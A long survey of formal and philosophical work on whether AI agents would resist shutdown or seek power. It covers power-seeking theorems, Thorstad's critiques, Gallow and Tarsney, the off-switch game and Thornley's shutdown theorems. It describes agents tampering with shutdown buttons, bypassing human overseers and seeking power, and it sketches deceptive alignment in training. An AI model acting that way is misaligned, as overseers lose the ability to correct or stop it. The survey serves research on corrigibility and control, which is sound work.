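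Krakovna and Kramar put a trained agent in a new state, where it can either shut down or carry on, and assume that it can't get from there to any state it visited in training. The rewards a goal gives the new states then don't affect whether it fits the training record, so they can rearrange those rewards and count as before. If the agent can reach and keep returning to n states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training record favour avoiding shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least nine in ten.

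The agent must be patient enough for repeated visits to add up, because the proof requires a state in which it can stay to count as more than one visit. With γ = 0.9, such a state counts as ten visits if it is one move away, but as less than half a visit if it is 30 moves away. With γ = 0.99, the state 30 moves away counts as about 75 visits.

Two other assumptions favour survival. Krakovna and Kramar let the agent collect the reward for shutdown only once, whereas in the earlier model it repeats forever. They also rule out negative rewards, although an agent facing only losses might do better to shut down.

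Most important, they assume that training picks a goal at random from the compatible ones, almost all of which attach arbitrary rewards to the new states. When the coin moved, the CoinRun agent kept doing something recognisable from its training, rather than behaving as if it had an arbitrary goal. Its designers hadn't intended that behaviour, but someone might have predicted it. Krakovna and Kramar list the random choice among the assumptions they want others to relax or test.

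### From staying on to taking control

Thorstad accepts the proofs but argues that they concern agents that avoid shutdown, while the takeover argument needs agents that pursue power to a catastrophic degree. He places shutdown avoidance later in the argument, where it answers people who say we could simply switch off a machine that was already trying to disempower us.

Turner and colleagues connect the two only through a conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents. Thorstad finds little argument for it. More power, in their sense, only puts an agent in a better position to achieve its goals, which might be to help humanity, save the whales or drink green tea. He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's suggestion that disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer others to interact with.

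A defender can reply that the theorems also apply to agents without dangerous aims. A machine whose only goal is to get green tea has the same reason as the chess robot to stop people from switching it off, and the most reliable way might be to take away their ability to do so. Shutdown avoidance could then cause a machine to seek control, as well as making that pursuit harder to stop.

This reply gives the machine a motive, but it doesn't show how far the machine would go. Persuading the operator or hiding a copy of itself might work just as well with less risk, and the model can't compare these strategies because it doesn't include an operator. Turner and colleagues wrote that they did not yet understand if, when or why power-seeking policies tend to disempower others. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that instrumental convergence is more likely to be predictive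 where agents have a chance at absolute or near-absolute power, so the gap between having a motive and disempowering others might be narrower in those cases. But Thorstad is right that nobody has derived catastrophic power-seeking from these theorems.

### Dreamland

Thorstad also asks what would happen if designers replaced the single shutdown state with a large network of states, which he calls Dreamland. Each state represents a harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep. An agent in Dreamland can move between any two of these states but can never leave the network.

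Suppose Dreamland has seven states, and the outcomes A, B and C are still available. If each of these ten possibilities is equally likely to have the highest reward, seven in ten goals favour entering Dreamland. When there was a single shutdown state instead, three in four goals favoured avoiding it. Now only three in ten favour avoiding Dreamland, although the machine does nothing of consequence in either Dreamland or shutdown.

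Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If most agents would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. But if a sophisticated agent would see that the seven states are much the same and value them alike, then counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour, both here and in the original argument.

The better reply accepts the second option and changes what is counted. Real goals are usually about features of the world, such as how much tea there is or who wins at chess. The seven dreams don't differ in those features, so they should count as one outcome. Turner and Tadepalli do something like this in Montezuma's Revenge when they attach rewards to items rather than to screens. If every item has a positive value, adding seven empty rooms gives no agent a reason to stay in them.

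Dreamland would also be a poor safety measure, even if the count were right. An agent that preferred dreaming to everything else would go there immediately and do no work. Its designers would then train it to prefer the outside world, which would leave them again with a machine that has a reason to avoid Dreamland.

I think the idea that many goals favour staying on survives with this reply, but it now depends on assumptions about what those goals are. Someone has to decide which features matter to a trained machine. If those include obeying its operators, a count over features could favour shutdown.

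### Which goals training produces

Thorstad also objects that rearrangements of an agent's goals are little evidence of what the agent is like. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would not make him any more likely to be a criminal, even though a crime would then have the highest value in 18 of the 24 arrangements, the same count as in the shutdown example.

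*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), an earlier version of his criticism, makes a similar point about designers. The theorems assume almost nothing about designers, so at most they show that designers ought to use some judgment. Turner and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They wrote that designers usually try to specify a good reward function and that some arrangements may be more likely in practice than others, but they thought it might still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

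Turner has since become one of the critics. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) describes his two papers as being about "irrelevant counting arguments" and regrets the thousands of hours he spent on such theorems. He argues that a network need not adopt its training reward as a goal, and that counting is a bad way to predict what training will produce.

He illustrates the second complaint with a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. Such sums have 19,999 possible answers, so only one in 19,999 of the functions that fit the examples gives the right answer to any particular new problem. The proportion that gets at least half the new problems right is too small to compute with ordinary tools. Someone who counted functions would therefore expect the network to fail, but it succeeded because training strongly favours some functions over others.

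This is a serious problem for the assumption of a random choice in Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, which is otherwise the best formal reply to Thorstad. But this doesn't show that training produces the goals people want. The CoinRun agent also generalised, but it had learned to run to the end of the level.

Another reply proposes a mechanism instead of counting goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a system with misaligned goals might behave well in training because it expects its supervisors to penalise anything else. Its good behaviour would earn high rewards, which would reinforce the goals that led to it. Once the system recognised that training was over, it would seek power more openly. If training works this way, goals that favour power are more common than they would be by chance. But the argument assumes a system that already has misaligned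 goals and understands its situation, so it needs evidence that training produces such systems.

### The claim that the theorems support

Turner and colleagues did answer the question they began with, showing that a machine doesn't need anything like a survival instinct to have a reason to resist shutdown. In situations with the right symmetries, at least half of the arrangements of any set of rewards give it such a reason, even when the rewards have nothing to do with survival. Resistance to shutdown would therefore not be a reliable sign of an unusual goal, much as Schelling showed that sharp segregation is not a reliable sign of strong preferences.

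The theorems don't show how likely a machine is to resist shutdown. If training gives 99 machines in 100 a goal under which shutdown is the best available outcome, then one in 100 has a reason to resist, whether there are three alternatives to shutdown or three million. Anyone who knows how often training produces each kind of goal can work out that share without counting arrangements. The count of 18 in 24 would still be correct even if no machine ever resisted. Evidence about actual machines has to come from elsewhere, such as experiments in which researchers give a trained model the opportunity to prevent its own shutdown.

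## Results about agents whose goals are unknown

The power-seeking theorems apply to agents that collect a reward at every step, in environments with certain symmetries. The philosophers Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), and Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, have tried to do without those restrictions. Both ask what we could predict about an agent if we knew that it was rational but not what it wanted. Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is mostly false, while Tarsney finds a "non-trivial grain of truth" in it. Their theorems don't contradict each other, and most of the disagreement comes from how they describe outcomes and what they think the thesis has to establish.

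### Drawing a goal at random

Both authors use decision trees, in which an agent follows a path through a series of forks to an outcome. The agent chooses the branch at some forks, and chance determines it at others. A complete plan for the agent's choices gives each outcome a probability, and this set of probabilities is called a *lottery*. In this setting, a rational agent follows the plan whose lottery has the highest expected utility. Tarsney doubts the usual argument that any sufficiently optimised agent must behave this way, but he adopts the assumption because it puts no limit on what the agent wants.

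Tarsney and Gallow both represent ignorance about the agent's goal by supposing that its utility function is drawn at random. The draw must not favour any outcome, because that would assume some knowledge of the goal. Tarsney therefore requires that swapping the utilities of two outcomes leave a utility function exactly as probable as before. Tarsney adds only that every range of possible functions has some chance of being drawn and that the agent almost certainly cares about something. Gallow assumes more, namely that the utility of each outcome has the same average and is as likely to fall a given distance above it as below, and that knowing how much the agent values one outcome doesn't help predict how much it values another.

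Thorstad's Dreamland is a problem for these assumptions too, because the answer depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Gallow's independence condition is also implausible for real goals, since an agent that wants tea will value a world with 1,000 cups almost exactly as much as one with 1,001.

The objection that training doesn't pick goals at random applies here too. Gallow thinks it reasonable to suspect that a system trained for a task is more likely to have that task as its goal than any of the countless alternatives, and he grants the random draw only to see what would follow. Tarsney offers no argument that the goals of real systems will be close to random. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow replied to readers of a draft that the distribution over goals was the natural place to object, but he asked anyone who objected to it which distribution he should use instead. That is a fair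 question for people who say that "most" goals favour power, because "most" has no meaning without a distribution, but people who would rather study what training produces don't have to answer it.

### Gallow's three biases

Gallow's imaginary superintelligence, Sia, chooses between "grand worlds", which are outcomes described in enough detail to include what Sia did to bring them about. Sia can therefore care about the means as well as the result. If it wants to calculate digits of pi, for instance, it might prefer not to interrupt the calculation to take over the world.

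Gallow proves that an agent with randomly chosen desires, facing a one-off choice between any two actions, is equally likely to prefer either one. Biases appear when there are more than two options or when the agent has later choices to make.

Sia is biased towards options that leave less to chance. Suppose options A and B each guarantee one outcome, while option C leads to one of two others, decided by a coin toss. If the utility of every outcome is drawn from the same bell curve, C is the best option about 30% of the time, and A and B about 35% each. C is the best less often because its utility is the average of two random numbers, which is less likely to be extreme than a single random number, and an option has to be unusually good to beat two rivals. The bias is limited, because with n options Sia chooses each of them with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25% when there are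 three.

Sia is also biased towards options that allow more choices later. If it can take a prize today or wait and take one of four others, it waits four times in five, by the same count as in the shutdown example. Similar reasoning gives a bias towards keeping its present desires. Suppose Sia can either keep its desires and later choose between *a* and *b*, or change them so that it will choose *a*. It compares one world in which its desires have changed with the better of two worlds in which they haven't. If the utilities of all three worlds come from the same distribution, it keeps its desires two times in three.

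Gallow denies that any of this amounts to seeking power, or even to self-preservation. In one of his examples, Sia can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Most of its possible plans begin with roulette, so a Sia with random goals is much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

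The biases may also conflict when Sia considers plans for gaining power. Eliminating humanity might leave Sia with more choices, but the plan would leave a lot to chance because it would depend on how people responded. Gallow told readers of his draft that he had no idea which bias would be stronger. He also warns that a more likely choice may still be unlikely. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion say 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone says either.

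The roulette example is rather contrived, because Sia loses all its later choices if it chooses safety. Usually death is what removes later choices, and a random Sia then tends to prefer living, as in the shutdown example. Gallow has shown that some decisions don't favour survival, but he can't say how common they are, because he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions that a superintelligence might face.

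### Power as a set of lotteries

In Tarsney's model, different actions can lead to the same outcome, and an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. He distinguishes three strengths of instrumental convergence. A ranking of options is *weakly* convergent if, for any two options, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one as the lower-ranked one, *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and *absolutely* convergent if it chooses the higher-ranked one with probability 1. Each definition requires this to hold for every distribution of goals that meets his conditions.

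| Option X gives more power than option Y by | Meaning | What Tarsney proves about a random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others | More likely to choose X, but not certain to |
| Interiority | X also allows a small shift in every direction from each of Y's lotteries | Chooses X with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | X offers a relabelled copy of every lottery that Y offers, and others | At least as likely to choose X, but not always more likely |

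Suppose an agent will end up with tea, coffee or cocoa, and never values two of them equally. Option Y gives it tea, and option X lets it choose between tea and coffee. This is an example of inclusion, because X offers everything Y does. Half of all random agents prefer coffee to tea, so they choose X. The other half will have tea either way, so they pick between X and Y at random. Three-quarters of the agents therefore choose X.

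For interiority, let Y give each drink a probability of 1/3, and let X allow the agent to raise any one drink to 1/2, leaving 1/4 for each of the others. Every agent with a favourite drink now strictly prefers X, and will pay something to get it. If the drinks have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, Y is worth 0.5 and X is worth

0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.625

Since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, this agent would accept up to a 20% risk of getting its least favourite drink in exchange for X. The theorem guarantees that some risk is worth taking, but how much depends on the agent's utilities.

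Tarsney argues that these results partly vindicate some familiar claims. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, which is whatever happens without it, and a surviving agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information never removes a lottery, because the agent can ignore what it learns. But he accepts that real choices rarely satisfy inclusion or interiority, since most actions rule out some option that another action would have kept available.

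Permuted inclusion covers more cases because the two options no longer have to lead to the same outcomes. The cost is a weaker result, as an example adapted from Tarsney's shows:

| Option | Tea | Coffee | Cocoa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| X, first plan | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| X, second plan | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

If we swap the labels "tea" and "coffee", Y becomes the first plan under X, so X offers a copy of Y and an extra plan. Yet every agent that prefers tea to coffee chooses Y, and every agent that prefers coffee chooses X, so half of all random agents choose each option. The extra plan doesn't make X more likely, because it is useful only to agents that would have chosen X anyway. Tarsney proves that combining relabelling with interiority makes X strictly more likely again.

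### Choices that no measure of power can rank

These definitions leave many pairs of options unranked. Tarsney proves that no definition could rank every pair and still be convergent, even if convergence requires only that agents be more likely to choose the higher-ranked of two options, and equally likely to choose either when they rank equally.

With three drinks, his proof compares two powers. The first rules out one drink and leaves the other two with equal chances. The second raises one drink's probability to 3/5 and leaves 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that is easy to please, with utilities of 1, 1 and 0, gets an expected utility of 1 from ruling out the bad drink and only 4/5 from raising a good one. An agent that is hard to please, with utilities of 1, 0 and 0, gets 1/2 from ruling out a bad drink and 3/5 from raising its favourite. So nearly all agents will choose the first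 power if nearly all are easy to please, and the second if nearly all are hard to please. Both populations as a whole treat the drinks alike, so we can't use indifference between outcomes to work out which population to expect.

More assumptions would determine what share of agents would rule a drink out. For example, if each drink's utility were an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, two agents in three would do so. Gallow's conditions also exclude populations made up mostly of agents that are hard to please. He can calculate more because he assumes more about goals, so his numbers are only as reliable as those assumptions.

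Tarsney thinks the gaps matter less if an agent has a good chance of *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can choose any lottery over outcomes, so no agent can do better without it. He regards absolute power as an idealisation, but nearly absolute power would be almost as attractive.

Suppose an agent currently has a 1/3 chance of getting each drink, and a failed bid for absolute power would leave it with its least favourite. Every agent would make the bid if its chance of success were above 2/3, and the hardest to please would make it at anything above 1/3. But an agent that already had a 95% chance of its favourite drink, and otherwise got its least favourite, would need a chance of success above 95%. Tarsney says that power will tempt most agents unless their prospects without it are already very good or they would lose a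 lot by seeking it. He thinks his results might predict rather little in a world of many competing agents, where none could hope for anything like absolute power.

So the prediction improves only if we assume that the agent could take over, which the model can't show. Power in Tarsney's sense also doesn't have to come at anyone's expense. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who each have absolute power, because they are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking. He expects power to become at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but leaves the proof to others.

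### Where Gallow and Tarsney disagree

Gallow and Tarsney differ mathematically mainly in what they count as an outcome. If outcomes record what the agent did, as Gallow's do, two different actions never lead to the same outcome. Inclusion and interiority then never hold between them, so Tarsney's strongest theorem does not apply. Permuted inclusion can still hold. For example, the possible outcomes of waiting for one of four prizes include a relabelled copy of the outcome of taking today's prize, plus others, so both Gallow and Tarsney would expect a bias towards waiting.

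When Sia can care about whether its desires change, it changes them one time in three in the example above, but if it cares only about getting *a* or *b*, it never prefers to change them.

Real agents probably fall somewhere between Gallow's model and Tarsney's. Gallow's independence condition implies that we can't infer anything about how much Sia values a stolen fortune from how much it values the same fortune earned, which seems too extreme for a machine that people built to get results. Tarsney's main model has the opposite fault because it excludes any dislike of seizing power. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, such a dislike is no more likely than a liking for it, so there might still be a tendency towards power on balance. That reasoning would not apply to a system that developers had successfully trained to dislike seizing power.

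Like Thorstad, Gallow objects to the step from "power would be useful" to "the agent will pursue it", because pursuing power has drawbacks. Some people have told him that a superintelligence would face smaller drawbacks. He answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so they are assuming something about its desires. This answers only part of their point, because the chance of failure also depends on ability. In the drinks example, a better chance of success is enough to make the bid worthwhile for agents whose desires haven't changed.

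Gallow tests Bostrom's suggestion that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence, and a slight bias falls far short of that. Tarsney doesn't defend the suggestion either. He remarks that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about, but he doesn't derive that probability for any real system.

### Present goals and future goals

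Both authors assume that an agent judges the future by its present goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent can be rational about means without preserving its goals. An agent that abandons a goal will fail to achieve it, but by then it no longer has that goal, so it never neglects the means to a goal it still has.

A critic, quoted in a forum discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, replies with the case of Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue and will lose her wish to paint it unless she presses a button on the first day. If she decides not to press it, she knowingly prevents herself from achieving a goal she still has. The reply seems right for any agent that maximises expected utility by its present standards. One of the paper's authors says in the same discussion that they don't predict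 that AI systems will change their goals, only that doing so would not be irrational. The paper therefore doesn't refute Gallow's argument for a bias towards keeping desires, but it does identify a premise that the argument needs, which is that agents judge the future by their present goals. Finding out whether trained systems do this requires studying those systems.

### Power rather than what?

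In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action. Acquiring extreme amounts of resources would help with almost any goal compared with acquiring none, but not compared with acquiring moderate amounts. For example, someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with $1 as with $1 million.

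In Tarsney's terms this is a tie, since a millionaire can do whatever a person with a dollar can. The agent has no reason to pay for the million, and a small cost would deter it. More resources do help with goals that have no natural limit, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible. Sharadin says that nobody has given a reason to expect most goals to need extreme resources, and picking goals at random doesn't supply one unless we first decide how to count them.

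The comparison also gives people some influence over what an agent does. Sharadin points out that if every agent, artificial or human, had a guaranteed basic income, agents would rarely have to choose between extreme resources and none. By contrast, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who regard the debate between Gallow and Tarsney as unresolved, describe how people might keep destroying and replacing AI systems, take the products of their labour and frustrate most of their goals. An agent in that position would have much less to lose by bidding for power.

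## Games and theorems about switching a machine off

None of these theorems includes a person who can step in. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and three colleagues added one who can switch the machine off. They called a machine *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves their ability to correct it as it develops.

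Soares and colleagues looked for a change to a machine's utility function that would make it accept shutdown and leave the rest of its behaviour alone. If a chess robot would otherwise have played 1,000 more games, designers could credit it with those games whenever someone switches it off. A credit of 999 games would still give it a reason to resist, and a credit of 1,001 would give it a reason to press the switch itself. The best they could achieve was a machine that is indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off, so it has no reason to keep the switch working.

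### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, changed what the machine is trying to do. Their robot wants whatever the human wants, but it doesn't know exactly what that is. It is considering an action that would give the human some utility U, which may be negative. The human knows U but can't simply write it down for the robot. The robot moves first and has three options:

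- It can act at once, bypassing the human, for a utility of U.
- It can switch itself off, for a utility of 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, for a utility of U, or switches it off, for a utility of 0.

The robot's incentive to defer is the amount it gains by waiting:

incentive to defer = expected utility of waiting − the larger of (expected utility of acting, 0)

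A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting therefore yields U or 0, whichever is larger. Acting always yields U and switching off always yields 0, so neither can do better than waiting. If the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, waiting is strictly better on average, even if the robot is 99% sure the action is good.

The proof depends on the human's choice being evidence about U. If the human pressed the switch at random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options. Much the same is true for the chess robot, because the operator's decision to switch it off isn't evidence about how many games it could play.

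### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose the robot thinks that an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7

A perfect judge would stop the action whenever it was bad, so deferring to one is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Now suppose that the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

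0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.1 × e × (−20) = 9 − 11e

This is less than 7 when e is greater than 2/11, or about 18%. Above that error rate, the robot bypasses the human, even though its objective is still the same as the human's.

The threshold moves with the robot's beliefs:

| Robot's belief about the action | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Highest error rate at which the robot defers |
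|---|---|---|---|
| +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| +10 (99%) or −20 (1%) | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| +10 (90%) or −2,000 (10%) | −191 | 9 | 4% |

In the last case, a robot that won't defer switches itself off, because it thinks acting is far too dangerous. The robot in the second row is the worrying one, because it is nearly certain that its plan is good and so bypasses people who are right 97% of the time.

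The threshold exists because the robot waits for permission only if a refusal would change its decision. With an error rate of 10%, the human rejects 9% of all proposals correctly and another 9% by mistake. A rejected action is therefore as likely to be bad as good, so carrying on would be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5, and the robot stops. With an error rate of 20%, the human rejects 8% correctly and 18% by mistake. Carrying on after a rejection would then still be worth about +0.8, so the robot would do so despite the refusal.

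The type of error matters too. If the human sometimes approves bad actions but never blocks good ones, deferring is worth 9 − 2e, which is never less than 7. If the human sometimes blocks good actions but never approves bad ones, the robot stops deferring at an error rate of 2/9. So this robot has a reason to bypass the switch if its supervisor is overcautious enough, but not if its supervisor is too permissive.

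Hadfield-Menell and colleagues didn't regard every bypass as a failure. They point out that nobody should give a toddler, riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car, a big red off switch. They modelled a human who mostly makes mistakes when little is at stake, and a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². They found that

incentive to defer = σ² × (human's responsiveness) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the robot)

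Responsiveness is the average rate at which the human becomes more likely to approve an action as U rises. The formula compares uncertainty with confidence. A robot that is completely certain of U will bypass any human who might make the wrong decision.

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less valuable to its user, so designers can't solve the shutdown problem by making the robot doubt everything. The loss in value was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from.

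Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumptions of a bell curve and a particular pattern of human error. They treated a fallible human as a rational player who sometimes wants the exact opposite of what is good for them. However complicated the robot's beliefs are, its best move then depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average utility if good and if bad, and the probability that the human judges correctly in each of those cases. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) calls this set-up artificial, but the set-up does show that the trade-off between the robot's confidence and the human's reliability doesn't depend on the bell curve.

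### What each side knows

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that a robot may bypass even a perfectly rational human whose goals it shares.

In their example, a human wants an assistant to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

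| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human does best to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The two can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code, which gives (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Always waiting does worse, even though the human makes no mistakes, because the assistant has information that the human needs and no way to pass it on.

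If the assistant could tell the human which type of code it had, the human could make every decision, and the average payoff would rise to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that this holds generally: if the assistant can communicate everything it observes, it can always leave the decision to the human. But giving the human more information, giving the assistant less, or allowing limited communication can each make the assistant defer less often in the best joint strategy, even though more information or communication never lowers the best achievable payoff.

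In the opposite limiting case from the same work, an assistant that observes everything the human observes never needs to ask. The off-switch game avoids this because the human always knows U and the robot doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, since a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, consult that source and then decide. In the worked example, deferring to a human with a 10% error rate is worth 7.9. If the robot could learn U perfectly from the human's old emails, bypassing the human and reading the emails before deciding would be worth 9.

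The game also assumes that the robot loses nothing by asking. Deferring to a perfect judge gains the robot only 2 in the example, so it would act at once if it would lose more than that by waiting for an answer. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) combines private information on both sides with penalties for asking and for oversight, which reduce the advantage of asking. Finally, the game assumes that a robot that obeys is actually off. *Human Control* (2023) treats the decision to obey and the shutdown itself as separate events, and counts a system as shut down only if any subagents have stopped too.

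### Deferring and learning

The philosopher Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that the proof needs assumptions that real machines may well not satisfy. One is that the robot values information. This is true of an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will revise its probabilities correctly. It can fail for an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case, because such an agent may give more weight to the harm from misleading evidence than to the benefit of good evidence. It can also fail for an agent that thinks its own reasoning might go wrong. A sophisticated machine would have reason to think so, because revising probabilities exactly is too hard to compute in general.

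Neth's other argument applies even to an ideal reasoner. An assistant called Rob thinks that booking a certain hotel would give Alice a utility somewhere between −10 and 90, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40. If Alice never makes mistakes, asking her first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because there is a 90% chance that she would enjoy the hotel, and her average utility in those cases is 45. Asking adds only 0.5, so Rob will book without asking if Alice's error rate is above about 1.2%.

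In this case, Rob would still never lose by hearing Alice's answer and then deciding for itself. Deferring is different because Rob also gives up the option of overruling her. With an error rate of 2%, Rob would book the hotel whatever Alice said, so listening to her would not help her.

Neth accepts that Rob is right to ignore an unreliable signal if Rob's initial probabilities are reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly, and they now have to give the robot the right initial beliefs about those preferences, which is presumably just as hard. Suppose the action in the worked example is really as likely to be bad as good, and the human's error rate is 20%. The robot still believes that the chance of a bad result is only 10%, so it acts at once. The true expected utility of acting is −5, while deferring would have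 been worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.2 × (−20) = 2.

Neth's objection is strong against the claim that uncertainty alone makes a machine safe, but weaker against the claim that uncertainty helps, since Neth accepts that uncertain machines might defer most of the time. Neth replies that one failure could be irreversible, and that people mislead others, and even themselves, about their preferences too often to assume failures would be rare. Building a machine to believe that people never mislead it wouldn't be a good solution, because the machine would be bad at any task that requires understanding people.

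### Thornley's shutdown theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thornley (2024) asks what an agent that already has preferences would do about a shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent humans from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Its choice affects how likely the button is to be pressed, but not what happens if it is pressed or if it isn't.

The theorem assumes six conditions. Thornley went through them looking for one that a useful agent could safely break:

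| Condition | Meaning | Thornley's view of breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available | Shows some promise, but Soares and colleagues found ways in which one such design fails |
| Backward Induction | The agent predicts what would follow each action and uses this to choose | The agent couldn't think even one step ahead, so it would hardly be useful |
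| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The agent doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button | A natural candidate, but at most part of the solution |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between prospects that the agent values equally makes no difference to it | Hard to see how this would help |
| Transitivity | An agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z | Hard to see how this would help |
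| Better Chances | An agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y | The agent would lack minimal good sense about risk |

An agent that meets all six conditions will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and to cause the pressing if it prefers what it expects after shutdown.

Suppose staying on is worth 10 to the agent and shutdown is worth 4. If the agent leaves the button alone, the humans will press it with probability 0.5, so leaving it alone is worth 7. If tampering reduces that probability to 0.1, tampering is worth 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.4. Tampering doesn't lower either value and the agent has no objection to it, so it tampers. The theorem depends only on the order of the agent's preferences, not on these numbers, so it covers more agents than the earlier results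 of Soares and colleagues, which concerned agents that maximise expected utility.

This argument doesn't apply to an agent with no preference either way, but Thornley's second theorem suggests that useful agents will rarely lack a preference. The theorem adds a condition called Completeness, which requires that, given any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. If it is indifferent, the slightest improvement to either prospect would make the agent prefer that one.

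An agent might discover between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two, it must prefer a long run with three facts to that short run. It can therefore be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run. Of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long one, the agent must have a preference in at least 30.

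A third theorem addresses the hope that an agent won't tamper if doing so requires too great a sacrifice. Suppose the fact-finder is patient enough to prefer 101 facts at the next step to 50 facts now. It would then give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would make it lose the 101. More patient agents would give up more, and people generally want patient agents because long projects require them.

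### Why the two results point in opposite directions

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot will protect its off switch under their assumptions, and Thornley proves that an agent will usually interfere with its button under his. The worked example shows why both can be right. If the robot waits for a perfect judge, the human stops it one time in ten, and the action is worth 10 whenever it goes ahead. Disabling the switch makes staying on less valuable, because the robot then always goes ahead and the action is worth only 7 on average.

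Thornley's setting rules this out because tampering there changes only the chance of shutdown, not what happens if the agent stays on. His theorem therefore doesn't apply to the off-switch game, where the human blocks bad actions and allows good ones. The button in Thornley's model interrupts the agent without improving anything it cares about.

### Machines that have been asked to stop

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that Thornley's proof supports the takeover argument only with further assumptions. He doesn't challenge the proof itself. For the takeover argument to work, machines must resist shutdown when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe and someone has asked them to stop, not just on some occasions.

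Thorstad argues that the theorem describes unconditional preferences, which can differ from an agent's preferences conditional on a request. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting than not eat it, but prefers to drop it when told to. Thorstad also adds a step to the model in which a human may ask the agent to shut down before it decides what to do about the button.

A request to stop could change the agent's choice by giving it evidence that carrying on would be harmful. In the worked example, a refusal from a human with a 10% error rate lowers the value of acting from 7 to −5. Thornley's theorem can still hold in this case, but it then implies that the agent will help to switch itself off. A request could also change the agent's choice if the agent cares about respecting people's wishes. Such an agent might not mind tampering with a button in general but object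 to doing so after someone has asked it to stop, which would violate the theorem's condition about button manipulation.

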